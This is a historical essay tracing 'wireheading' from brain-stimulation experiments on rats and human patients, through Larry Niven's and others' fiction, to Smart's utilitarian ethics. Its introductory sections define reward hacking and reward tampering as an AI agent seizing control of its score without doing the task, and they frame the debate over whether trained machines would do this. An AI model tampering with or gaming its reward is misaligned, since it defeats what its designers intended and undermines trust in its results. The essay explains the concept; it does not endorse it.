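# Wireheading: how an idea from Larry Niven's fiction became a problem in AI safety

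## Reward signals and the brain-stimulation experiments

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of a reward system in place of the activities that normally trigger it. In a person, it means sending electric current through a fine wire into certain regions deep in the brain to produce the effect of a reward. In a machine, it means that an agent that learns from a score takes control of the score and raises it without doing the task the score was meant to encourage. The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which "wireheads" are people addicted to such a current. Niven drew on laboratory work with rats that began at McGill University in Montreal in 1953.

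Many people say they would refuse to have the wire implanted. Some AI researchers have cited that reluctance to argue that an intelligent machine would not tamper with its own reward, and others have answered that a machine trained on reward would have no such reluctance. Both sides assume something about what the current does to a brain. Experimenters had studied that question for years before philosophers took it up, and their results are less clear-cut than people often make them sound.

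### The vocabulary

A reward signal is the number, or in a brain the neural event, that a learning system receives and that strengthens the behaviour before it. The reward function is the rule that computes the signal from what happened. Suppose a warehouse owner wants customers to receive their parcels, and pays a worker thirty cents for every parcel he scans on its way out. Each payment is a reward signal, and the reward function is thirty cents per scan, so the worker is paid even if the parcel never reaches the customer.

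Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. If warehouse workers are paid for each parcel they scan, a worker who picks out the small, light parcels and leaves the heavy ones on the shelf is reward hacking, even though he hasn't interfered with how his pay is calculated. Reward tampering, the usual technical name for wireheading in AI, is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent changes the process that produces the reward, or that process's inputs. A worker does this if he types a larger number into the payroll file, or tapes a barcode under the scanner and leaves it reading all night. The boundary between tampering and other reward hacking is not sharp, since scanning the same parcel twice could count as either.

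A utility function is a rule for ranking outcomes, which an agent uses to choose among its plans. Unlike a reward signal, it doesn't have to be received by anyone. Suppose a volunteer at a food bank ranks outcomes by how many families eat tonight. Typing a larger number into the food bank's records does nothing for him, because it feeds nobody. He may be wrong about how many families ate, but he gains nothing by fooling himself. Much of the later argument about machines is about whether an agent trained on a reward signal ends up resembling the volunteer or the man at the payroll file.

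An animal's reward function is largely inherited wiring, which turns sugar on the tongue into activity deeper in the brain. An electrode in the right spot can trigger that activity, or something close to it, without any sugar.

### A badly aimed electrode

James Olds, a psychologist working under D. O. Hebb at McGill, found such a spot by accident. As Olds (1956) recounted in *Scientific American*, a group at Yale had just located an area low in the midline of the brain where stimulation made an animal avoid whatever had triggered it. Olds wanted to know whether an animal would seek stimulation in other parts of the brain. In one rat, an electrode meant for the reticular system of the midbrain ended up in a nerve pathway from the rhinencephalon, a group of forebrain structures that anatomists then associated with smell.

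Olds gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it wandered into one corner of a large box, and it kept coming back to that corner. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he used a hand-held button to deliver the current for a quarter of a second at a time, and noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. He went home and announced that he had made a real discovery, and on Monday he demonstrated it to the rest of the laboratory.

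Olds at first thought the behaviour was curiosity. He changed his mind on the second day, when he rewarded the rat with a small shock for each step towards a different corner and it got there within five minutes. After that he could direct it almost anywhere in the box. On a T-shaped platform it learned to turn right for current, then left when the experimenter switched sides. Olds next tested the rat after 24 hours without food, in a T with mash at the end of both arms and current available halfway down the right one. It learned to go to the halfway point, where it always stopped, never going on to the food.

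Olds and his colleague Peter Milner published the discovery in December 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. The septal area, the best-known site, lies deep in the front of the brain near the midline. In brain stimulation reward, as the effect is now called, an animal or person repeats an action because it delivers current to certain brain regions.

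To measure the strength of the effect, the experimenters used a Skinner box, in which the rat could press a lever to stimulate its own brain. The first rat learned to do this in two to five minutes and then pressed about once every five seconds. After half an hour, the experimenter cut the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. When the current was back on, a single shock given without a lever press was enough to start the rat pressing again.

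That sleeping rat fits poorly with the later image of an animal consumed by craving. Its desire for current seems to have depended a good deal on having just received some. Nor did any rat choose to have an electrode. Experimenters implanted it, and the rat came across the stimulation by accident and learned from its effects. Unlike the rats, people who say they would refuse the wire are judging it in advance, from a description.

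### What rats would do for current

Four years later, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the work in *Science*, beginning with its consequences for theory. Many psychologists then held the drive-reduction theory, in which hunger or injury creates a drive by flooding the nervous system with stimulation, and a reward is only the fall in stimulation when the animal meets the need. Olds, however, had found many places in the brain where adding stimulation was itself rewarding. He and his colleagues had put 76 electrodes into rats' brains, trying to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random. The rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the points and avoided the current at 11, and at the other 29 it had no motivational effect.

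Olds's map made reward look like a mechanism with a location in the brain, which a wire could reach. This matters for the later idea of wireheading because having the reward without satisfying a need would make little sense if reward were only the satisfaction of that need.

The rates of pressing varied enormously with the site. A rat with no current to gain stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay beneath the only opening in the box, and then five times an hour or less. With current available, Olds gave these figures:

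| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

The rates of thousands of presses an hour therefore come from this later work and from particular sites, and the first rat pressed the lever far less often. The rate is also not a simple measure of desire. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. Olds thought the top rate at any site probably reflected how many reward cells were within reach of the electrode tip.

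Olds also worried that the pressing might be some sort of compulsion, produced by a small box with nothing else in it. So he had hungry rats run a maze, one group for food and another for current. The current group learned almost as fast as the food group and by the end ran just as fast. Olds drew attention to the first run of each day, before the rats had felt any current that day. The current group took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. The first rat may have needed a free shock to start pressing its lever again, but these rats remembered where the current was and ran to it without one.

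Another apparatus tested how much pain a rat would accept for the stimulation. The rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at a lever on the far side. The experimenter kept raising the shock to its feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. Olds estimated that in some cases the drive for self-stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

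Rats given an hour a day at the pedal kept up the same rate for months. When Olds let them press for a day or two without a break, whether they became satiated depended, again, on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. A rat with one in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Olds called this genuine satiation. The septal area is the site named in the title of the 1954 paper, so "insatiable" poorly describes how rats respond to stimulation there.

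### Whether the rats starved

Olds's own account doesn't report that the rats of 1954 pressed the lever until they starved to death, though that story still circulates. His first rat at the lever had a half-hour session and then napped, and even the 26-hour run ended in sleep. The experimenter had withheld food for a day from the rat that passed by the mash, and the rat gave up only the meal at the end of a runway.

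Rats did later starve themselves for current, in experiments reported separately in 1965 by G. Spies and by Routtenberg and Lindy, in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. The rats were offered food and current together for a limited time each day, and had no food at any other time. A rat that spent the session on the lever for current then had nothing to eat until the next day. Some rats kept choosing the current as their weight fell, and could continue to the point of starvation.

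The fullest description of how this works comes from Rossi and Stutz (1978), who tested sixteen rats in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*. The rats went without water for 23½ hours a day and could press a lever for it during the remaining thirty minutes. Once a rat pressed steadily for water, the experimenters switched on a second lever that delivered brain stimulation and left both levers active for four days. They counted a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for water at less than half its earlier rate on all four days, with no sign of recovery. Eight rats met that standard and almost entirely neglected the water, while the other eight kept drinking. When the experiment was repeated with food on the same schedule, the eight rats that had neglected water also neglected food, and the other eight ate.

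Spies had suggested that hungry rats neglected food because the current imitated the brain's own signal that food had arrived, so they no longer felt hungry. Routtenberg thought that changes in temperature and blood glucose might suppress eating. Rossi and Stutz tested such ideas by recording the timing of every stimulation that each rat gave itself during the competition, then repeating the same pattern of stimulation while only the food or water lever worked. The rats now received the current without having to press a lever for it, and their eating and drinking did not drop significantly. So the current had not removed their hunger, and they had neglected food because they were busy working for stimulation, which they pursued harder.

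The two groups differed in where their electrodes were placed. Seven of the eight self-depriving rats had theirs in the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had its electrode in the ventral tegmental area, where branches of the tract converge. None of the rats that kept eating had an electrode in the bundle. Rossi and Stutz admitted that they could not separate the effect of electrode position from that of reward strength, because the self-deprivers had also pressed faster for current before the competition began.

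The starvation result is real, but it needs the right electrode and a short daily window. Rats do not always prefer brain stimulation to sugar pellets. Depending on the pulse rate and the amount of sugar, they have preferred the sugar or shown no preference. Stutz's own explanation was that the current is potent and arrives at once. A rat in a thirty-minute session chooses between an immediate jolt and an immediate pellet, not between a life on current and some other life, which is the choice philosophers later put to people.

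### What patients said

Human patients could describe what the current felt like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, gave several of his patients push-buttons that controlled electrodes in their brains. The physiologist José Delgado, one of the Yale group whose work had prompted Olds's search, surveyed what was known by the end of the 1960s. The patients were ill, mostly with epilepsy, schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, and nearly everything on record about their feelings comes from the notes of the doctor who implanted the electrodes.

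*Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (Delgado, 1969) describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator for seventeen weeks. A counter logged how often he pressed each button, and he most often pressed the one that stimulated the septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The same button greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him a second reason to press it. Heath had similarly concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), a report on two patients, that people will stimulate some regions of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

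Delgado also reports results for 65 patients with a total of 643 electrode contacts. Stimulation at 360 of these points made patients relaxed, comfortable and perhaps a little sleepy. Another 31 points put them in a definitely good mood. Only eight produced euphoria beyond the normal range, with loud laughter and requests for more, and even these may not match the popular idea of a wire that gives unlimited bliss. About 200 points brought on anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant states, and 38 gave mixed results. At the last three, patients had what the investigators called an orgasm, after which they were satisfied and wanted no more stimulation for some time.

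Some of the pleasure does look genuine. One of Delgado's own patients, a 36-year-old woman, felt a pleasant tingling down her left side, giggled, and said that she enjoyed it "very much". An 11-year-old boy with severe epilepsy said that the tests made him feel good after eight of sixteen stimulations at one point in his brain, but said nothing similar during the 22 minutes when Delgado's team stimulated other points. These are the clearest statements of enjoyment, but neither patient had a button to press, so they don't show whether the patients craved the stimulation.

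The most famous case, and the murkiest, is that of a 24-year-old man known as B-19, which Heath published in 1972. B-19 was suicidally depressed and had temporal lobe epilepsy, and Heath hoped to use the electrodes to turn him from homosexuality to heterosexuality. B-19 was in police custody for marijuana possession when he agreed to take part. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath as writing that B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions, and that he protested whenever anyone took the stimulation unit away. According to Heath, B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth.

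There are two incompatible accounts of how B-19 felt. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) write that the patient reported pleasure and euphoria and that staff observed both. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, which draws on an interview with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, he probably took no pleasure in the stimulation at all. The BBC's account goes further than the evidence, since Heath did record a report of pleasure. But that report is a paraphrase by investigators with a treatment to promote, and Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt nice. It aroused him and made him want sex, but never served as a substitute for it. The evidence for his pressing and his protests is stronger than the evidence for his pleasure.

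Heath's patients used their buttons under supervision, but the patient who comes closest to the addict of fiction took her stimulator home. Portenoy and colleagues describe her case in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), and the psychology blog Mind Hacks reproduces the central passage in *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She was 48 and had an electrode in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain. Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she ran it continuously at three quarters of the maximum and added short bursts at full power, though these did not bring her to orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

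Two details bear on the later debate. She frequently tampered with the device to get more current than it was set to give, which is a literal case of reward tampering. At times she also begged to have her access to the stimulator limited, then demanded it back after a short while. She therefore sometimes refused stimulation knowing full well what it was like, but the refusal did not last. Over her last two years of compulsive use, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, a sense of unreality about herself, and long stretches of almost complete inactivity. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that a person can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. This is a single case, although Mind Hacks mentions another from 2005, a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like feeling he got from switching his stimulator on and off.

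### Wanting without liking

A lever press shows that an animal acted to get the current again. The animal may have pressed the lever because it enjoyed the current, but it may also have been seeking relief from something unpleasant, or been drawn to the lever without any enjoyment. The rats in Olds's maze plainly went looking for the current, which rules out a twitch or a habit formed in the small box, but an animal can look for something it does not enjoy. In his last publication, in 1977, Olds left open whether the self-stimulation sites had anything like pleasure in common.

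To get further, experimenters needed a measure of enjoyment that did not depend on the animal working for anything. Berridge and others found one in facial reactions to taste. Human babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. An experimenter can trickle sugar solution into a rat's mouth and count the licks and gapes, whether or not the rat would have crossed the cage to get it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, call what this test measures "liking" and contrast it with "wanting", the drive to seek a thing out. They use the quotation marks to show that they mean measurable reactions, which may or may not come with a conscious feeling.

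In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that the brain produced pleasure through dopamine, a chemical messenger in the pathways that self-stimulation excites. Berridge expected that rats without it would stop liking sugar. He and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. The rats no longer wanted rewards, and stopped eating, drinking or pursuing anything else of their own accord. But they still liked sugar, and licked their lips as before when it was put in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it.

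Raising dopamine, by contrast, makes rats work harder for food and eat more of it without increasing the licking. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation, has the same effect. With the current on, rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking and, if anything, some disgust. In an experiment that the BBC describes, Berridge fitted the cage with a small metal stick that gave a mild shock to any rat that touched it. Ordinary rats learned to keep away after one or two touches. Rats whose dopamine system he had activated became engrossed by the stick, sniffing and nuzzling it and returning repeatedly despite the shocks. An observer who counted only their approaches would conclude that they enjoyed being shocked.

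People show the same separation between wanting and liking. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give chocolate milkshakes normal ratings. Robinson and Berridge also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were choosing equally between them, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

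Studies of electrodes in patients' brains suggest the same, though the evidence is thinner. Doctors stimulated the nucleus accumbens, which is close to Heath's septal sites, in people with severe depression. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one man said that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral and meant to go. He went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again. Both expressed a new wish to do something, but neither reported any pleasure from the current.

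Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own theory, and they acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still write as though dopamine and pleasure rose and fell together. Their theory can still be true if some electrodes give pleasure. Delgado's giggling patient is hard to explain otherwise, and cocaine, which raises dopamine, is certainly pleasant, perhaps because it also recruits the brain's own opioids. But the rats became famous because people assumed that stimulation they kept pressing for must feel wonderful, and the work undermines that assumption.

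A person who turns down the wire because they imagine it as perfect pleasure is refusing something that most of the electrodes on record did not deliver. The experiments give better evidence that stimulation can drive behaviour. Portenoy's patient pursued the current at the expense of nearly everything else and sometimes begged to be kept from it. A reward signal, as defined above, is whatever strengthens the behaviour before it, so a learning program can have one whether or not it enjoys anything.

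## Niven's current addicts, the droud and the tasp, 1969 to 1982

Larry Niven, who published his first story in 1964, set much of his early fiction in a shared future called Known Space, where humans have settled the asteroid belt and met several alien species. In this future, a surgeon can run a wire into the pleasure centre of a customer's brain. The customer connects the wire to a wall socket through a small transformer called a droud, and the current gives him pleasure for as long as he stays connected. Niven called such people current addicts or wireheads.

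A reader who has talked to Niven about the stories says, in a comment on SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review*, that Niven usually starts a story from an idea he finds in a science magazine. Olds described his rats in *Scientific American* in 1956, and Niven's stories mention a similar experiment. In Niven's version, the rats ignore food and press the lever until they die, which Olds's first rats did not do.

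Niven also stipulated that the wire in Known Space gives bliss every time. The experiments had left this open, since few of the electrodes in Delgado's survey produced strong pleasure, and some patients pressed their buttons without clearly enjoying the result. A Known Space character who turns down the wire is turning down real pleasure, so the fiction tests the refusal intuition more cleanly than the experiments did. This history uses that term for the common but not universal judgement that one would say no to the wire.

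### The death of Owen Jennison

Niven's first story about current addiction appeared in the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy* as "The Organleggers". It was later reprinted as "Death by Ecstasy". The story is set in 2123, and its narrator, Gil Hamilton, is a detective with ARM, the United Nations police force. When the story begins, he is investigating a gang of organleggers, criminals who deal in human organs for transplant.

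The bookseller AbeBooks reprints the opening of *Death by Ecstasy* online. A tenant in a huge Los Angeles apartment block is two weeks behind with his rent, and nobody can remember seeing him for many weeks. With eighteen billion people on Earth, the law protects privacy so strictly that the manager needs a judge's permit to use his passkey. Inside, the tenant, Owen Jennison, sits dead in an armchair with a month's growth of beard. A cord runs from a small black cylinder on top of his head to a socket in the wall. He has starved to death. Owen's papers name Gil as next of kin, so the police call him to identify the body.

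Owen was a Belter, someone who lived and worked among the asteroids, and he and Gil had mined there together for three years. Gil looks at the body and the room and says he doesn't believe it. His reasons are almost all about Owen's character. Owen would have phoned a friend if he had been in trouble. A Belter owns very little but guards what he has, such as a phial of Martian dust or a piece of metal that a surgeon once took out of his chest. But the room contains only new clothes, a new overnight case and a few new toiletries.

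Julio Ordaz, the Los Angeles detective on the case, suggests that Owen may not have noticed his surroundings. This is plausible, because a man who lives on current has no use for souvenirs. But one would expect a bare room whether Owen wanted nothing but the wire or somebody else had put him there. Gil chooses between these explanations based on what he knows of his friend, who he thinks would not have chosen the wire, least of all as a way to die.

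Gil is right. Someone who wanted Owen dead made him an addict and hooked him up so that he could not escape. Gil traces the murder to the organleggers. The death would have looked like suicide if Gil had not been sure what Owen would have refused to do.

The plot works only if readers find Gil's conviction reasonable. If they thought anyone might try the wire on a dull evening, Owen's death would be sad but not mysterious. Niven evidently expected them to agree that a man with work, friends and some pride would stay away from it. The story is some evidence of what a science-fiction writer in 1969 thought his readers would accept, but not that real people would refuse the wire, since Niven could choose to make Gil right.

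Gil also knows only what Owen would have chosen beforehand. Owen's character would have made him refuse, but it did not save him once the murderers had connected him. His grin doesn't show what his last weeks were like either. In the opening, little more than dried skin covers his skull, which is a plainer explanation for the grin than the SFF Remembrance critic's assumption that he smiled the whole time. Niven's readers have to take the bliss on trust, much as Heath's readers had to take his word for B-19's.

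### People who choose the wire

Other people in the story do choose it. SFF Remembrance explains that most people in Gil's world think current addicts have only themselves to blame, because anyone who has the operation knows that addiction will follow. Unlike a drinker, who can become an alcoholic gradually, a current addict has to go to a surgeon first, and after that he can barely function.

The customer knows what the wire does and decides once. This makes the choice unusually clear, which is one reason the wire later suited philosophical argument. But the harsh verdict assumes that someone who has never felt the current can understand what he is agreeing to. Portenoy's patient, who had felt it, begged for her access to the stimulator to be limited and then demanded it back.

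Niven's attitude had many precedents. In *Drug Themes in Science Fiction*, a survey for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, the novelist Robert Silverberg (1974) divided stories about mind-altering drugs into cautionary and visionary ones. In cautionary stories, the drug corrupts the user morally and may help a dictator take power, while in visionary stories it leads to powers or insights that people do not ordinarily have. Until the mid-1960s, professional science-fiction writers took the cautionary position almost automatically. They treated reliance on a drug as a weakness of character, as mainstream novelists treated heavy drinking.

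The droud belongs with the cautionary stories in this division, although Niven invented it just as such stories were going out of fashion. Silverberg attributed the older attitude partly to the market. Most science fiction was written commercially for a mass audience, and its writers generally adopted middle-class moral conventions, including the work ethic. If he is right, the contempt for wireheads in Known Space may come as much from a convention about idleness as from any insight into pleasure. The same doubt applies to people's intuition against the wire, which may come from seeing that such a life would lack something or from having learned to despise people who don't work.

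Silverberg's best example of a writer who changed his mind is Aldous Huxley. In *Brave New World* (1932), the state keeps its citizens content with a drug called soma, which Huxley despises. He later took mescaline and LSD, and in *Island* (1962) the people of his ideal society take a hallucinogen called moksha, which one of them calls the "truth-and-beauty pill". Huxley praised moksha for what it revealed, so his example doesn't show that people lose their contempt for artificial bliss once they have tried it. A wire that gives only pleasure is much closer to soma, and Huxley doesn't defend that kind of pleasure in *Island*.

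### Where the word came from

"Droud" and "current addict" both go back to the 1969 story, where Niven explains a droud in the opening as "a current addict's transformer". The story is also usually credited with coining "wirehead", but the evidence for this is weak, and the word does not occur in the opening.

In a Straight Dope message board discussion, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, one reader reported browsing through the whole story in the collection *The Long ARM of Gil Hamilton* and finding "current addiction" but not "wirehead". He did find "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", the second Gil Hamilton story, which came out in 1973 in the anthology *Ten Tomorrows*, according to Inventaire's *The Defenseless Dead*.

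A person browsing can easily miss a word, and the wording in the collection, a reprint, might differ from the magazine's. Still, 1973 is the earliest date at which anyone in the discussion claims to have found Niven using the word. A 1973 use rules out another poster's suggestion that he first used it in *The Ringworld Engineers*, at the end of the decade. Nobody there reports checking his 1970 novel *Ringworld*, which came out between the two Gil Hamilton stories.

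In the same discussion, one poster recalled that characters in William S. Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) have their pleasure centres wired and are called wireheads, but he gave no page. Another, who had read the book in Spanish, didn't remember this. The idea does seem to be older than Niven's version. A third poster pointed out that Cordwainer Smith used it, without the word, in "Golden the Ship Was—Oh! Oh! Oh!", a story from April 1959. F. Paul Wilson's characters with the same habit are called "buttonheads".

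The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates "organlegging" to 1969, but it doesn't list "wirehead" under any year from 1969 to 1974, or under 1976 or 1977. According to its *About This Site* page, the editors illustrate each word with the earliest example they can find, so they have evidently not recorded Niven using "wirehead" in 1969 or 1973. They also have no entry for "tasp".

Niven very probably popularized the word, but whether he coined it, and whether he did so in 1969, is uncertain. Searching the original *Galaxy* text and *Ringworld* would answer most of the question.

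### The tasp

*Ringworld* added a second device, the tasp, which stimulates the pleasure centre of another creature's brain from a distance, without surgery. The novel is about an expedition to an artificial ring with the area of about three million Earths (EBSCO, *Ringworld and The Ringworld Engineers by Larry Niven*). The leader, Nessus, is a puppeteer, one of a cautious two-headed species. His crew includes a kzin, a large catlike alien from an aggressive warrior culture. Nessus could never win a fight with him, so when the kzin tries to seize a ship, Nessus uses the tasp to stop him with a burst of pleasure.

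The droud and the tasp affect the brain in the same way but raise different problems. When Silverberg classified imaginary drugs, he separated those that simply give pleasure from those that let one being direct another's actions or desires. The droud resembles the first kind and the tasp the second. People in Known Space consider it a violation to use a tasp on someone without consent, even though it feels good.

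A tasp's operator can also train the target, because he decides which behaviour the pleasure follows. Olds had done this with his first rat when he steered it around a box by pressing a button. Somebody who has felt a tasp and wants more has to please whoever is holding it, unlike the owner of a droud, who gets the current from the wall. The refusal intuition doesn't protect the target, who never gets to make a choice.

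### Louis Wu's addiction and the breeding out of addicts

Niven returned to the wire in *The Ringworld Engineers*. *Galileo* magazine serialised it from July 1979 to January 1980, and the book came out in 1979, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Niven, Larry*. Its main character is Louis Wu, a human member of the first expedition to the Ringworld. At the start of *Ringworld*, he celebrates his two-hundredth birthday by moving from party to party around the world. According to *The Ringworld Engineers Book Review*, he spends most of his time between the two novels "under the wire", Niven's phrase for being on the current.

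Louis's addiction is hard to reconcile with Gil's reasoning about Owen. Louis is curious, sociable and brave, and has seen more of the universe than almost anyone. A friend of his could have been as confident as Gil that such a man would never use a droud, and would have been wrong. Niven gives no rule for telling in advance who will become addicted, like Louis, and who won't, like Owen. The detective story would be weaker if Niven had published Louis's story first.

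During the second expedition Louis gives up the wire, making him the only recovered current addict in Known Space. His recovery matters in the climax, when he smells a plant called tree-of-life, whose scent normally compels people to eat its root. Louis, who has already quit the wire, is able to walk away. His refusal is stronger than the one Gil attributes to Owen, because Louis knows exactly what he is giving up. It is also much rarer in the stories, and Niven presents it as the achievement of an exceptional man.

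Niven writes early in the same novel that a society which has just discovered current addiction sees it as a disaster, because addicts stop working and die of self-neglect. Some generations later it sees the habit as a mixed blessing. People who would once have become drunks, drug addicts or compulsive gamblers take the wire instead and are happier with it. After the operation it costs them almost nothing, and no dealer can control them. They also tend not to have children, so over the eight hundred years to Louis's time, people susceptible to the wire have been steadily dying out.

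The arithmetic is plausible given its premises. If susceptible people have half as many children as everyone else, and their children always inherit the trait, the ratio of susceptible to resistant people halves with each generation. Starting with one susceptible person in five, the ratio falls from 1:4 to 1:8 to 1:16, and reaches about 1:4,000 after ten generations. Eight hundred years allows about thirty generations of the usual length, though perhaps fewer in a world where people are still active at two hundred.

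Susceptibility to real addictions is only partly inherited, so selection would be slower than Niven suggests. It might also act on a different trait. Niven writes as though some people have enough self-control to withstand the wire, but the half of Rossi and Stutz's rats that gave up water for current differed from the other half in where their electrodes were. If every surgeon in Known Space places the electrode correctly, the wire may hook everyone who has it, whatever their character. Selection could then favour only people who never have the operation.

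After enough generations, such a population would recoil from the idea of the wire, but its members would still be helpless if someone connected them by force, as someone did to Owen. They would have inherited this aversion and might feel it strongly without having a good argument for it. In the later dispute about AI, this means that if people refuse the wire because of what happened to their ancestors, their refusal is a poor guide to what a machine would do. A machine has no such ancestors and would have the aversion only if its training or its designers supplied it.

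### Crichton, Robinson and other uses of "wirehead"

Michael Crichton reached a wider audience than Niven with *The Terminal Man* (1972), about a patient who becomes addicted without meaning to. Surgeons implant forty electrodes in the brain of Harry Benson, who suffers from violent seizures. When a small computer detects the start of a seizure, it sends a shock to stop it. Because some of the shocks stimulate his pleasure centre, they reward his brain for starting seizures, and the seizures become more frequent.

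Crichton's story is the closest of these to what AI researchers now call reward hacking. The surgeons wanted fewer seizures, but they had in effect built a reward function that reinforced each one. Benson's brain learns to trigger seizures without his consent. He does not tamper with the implant or decide to exploit it. The refusal intuition is of little use here, because no one ever offers Benson a life of artificial pleasure that he could turn down.

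Spider Robinson returned to the addict in the armchair in his short story "God Is an Iron", which appeared in the magazine *Omni* in May 1979. A slightly altered version became the second chapter of his novel *Mindkiller* (1982). In the story, Karen Scholz has had herself wired and intends to stay connected until she dies, but a burglar breaks into her home and finds her in time. The title is a pun: if someone who commits a felony is a felon, then God, who commits irony, is an iron.

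The scene is very like the one in Owen's flat, but Karen did this to herself. Her case suggests a limit to Gil Hamilton's inference, which depends on Owen having valued his life and is a poor guide to what a person in despair would choose. Karen sees the wire as a pleasant way to die. Robinson portrays her as more than a weakling who has only herself to blame, and Inventaire describes the short story as a social commentary on addiction.

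In *Mindkiller*, constant current overrides the desire for food and drink, as it apparently does in Niven's stories. The rat experiments give this only limited support. Rossi and Stutz's rats ate and drank almost normally when they did not have to work for the current, and a droud's user does not have to work for it either. An addict might still starve without losing his appetite, if he had to unplug himself to reach the kitchen or if the current was much stronger than anything the rats received.

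*Mindkiller* also has a villain, Jacques, who enslaves people by inducing ecstasy in them from a distance, much as the tasp does in Niven's stories. Robinson's novel uses "wireheading" for the practice and goes on to other technologies for manipulating the brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later credited both Niven and Robinson when he wrote about the idea.

A lexicographer of science fiction writes on OUPblog that few of the genre's many coinages are ever used by a second author, and that fewer still reach the wider language. "Wirehead" did both, though sometimes with a different meaning. In his Shaper/Mechanist stories, which began to appear in 1982, Bruce Sterling used it for people and cyborgs who can link their minds to computers. The link gives them access to a great deal of information, but not necessarily pleasure.

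Computer programmers used *wirehead* in a different sense. The Jargon File's *wirehead* entry, part of a long-running glossary of hacker slang, defines a wirehead as a hardware hacker, especially one who works on communications equipment, or as an expert in local networks. It gives the word's probable origin as the science-fiction term for an addict to electrical brain stimulation. FOLDOC's *wirehead* (1995), an entry in an online dictionary of computing, had the same definition by February of that year. These wireheads were known for being able to improvise an Ethernet terminator, the part that closes off the end of a network cable, from spare resistors.

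## Would people accept the machine? Smart, Nozick and the surveys

J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher who taught in Australia, discussed Olds's rats in a defence of utilitarianism. He first published it as *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics* (1961) and revised it for *Utilitarianism* (1973), a book he shared with his critic Bernard Williams. The revised text contains the passage about electrodes, so Smart published on the subject at least a year before Robert Nozick introduced his better-known experience machine.

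Smart judged actions only by their consequences, and he asked whether pleasure is the only thing that makes consequences good. Jeremy Bentham had thought so, and held that if one person enjoys poetry exactly as much as another enjoys the simple game of pushpin, neither experience is better. John Stuart Mill disagreed, saying it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Smart thought their disagreement affects what people should do in the case of the electrode, but seldom otherwise, because poetry and mathematics, unlike pushpin, usually lead to more pleasure later, for other people as well.

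Smart pictures "the voluptuary of the future" as a bald man with electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating and one for drinking. He wonders whether the man would neglect everything else, then supposes that he does his full share of work and spends a few contented hours at the switch afterwards, with no ill effects. A hedonist who counts only pleasure would have to call a society of such people the goal of all our striving. Smart answers "Surely not", though he immediately grants that evolution did not make human beings for anything higher.

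Smart took the rats' lever-pressing as a sign of pleasure, which later work on wanting and liking made doubtful. But his argument doesn't depend on the rats, because he can simply assume that the stimulation is pleasant, as Niven did.

Smart argues that a man can know he would be perfectly contented at the switch from tomorrow onwards and still dislike the prospect today. He compares this with the reverse case, when he hung in a cable car halfway up a mountain and fervently wished he had never got in. He had known when he bought the ticket that he would feel this way, yet he would have been annoyed if he had been refused one. For Smart, calling someone happy partly expresses approval of his kind of enjoyment, so two utilitarians can agree on everything the man at the switch feels and still disagree about whether he is happy. Smart sees this as a difference in ultimate attitude.

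Elsewhere in the same chapter, Smart gives a reason to distrust such attitudes. A child who got an electric shock whenever he tasted cheese would grow up disgusted by cheese itself. Smart uses this example to explain our repugnance at an imaginary sadist who is alone in the universe and harms nobody. The same conditioning could also explain repugnance at the man with the electrodes, since in ordinary life people who do nothing but enjoy themselves usually let somebody down.

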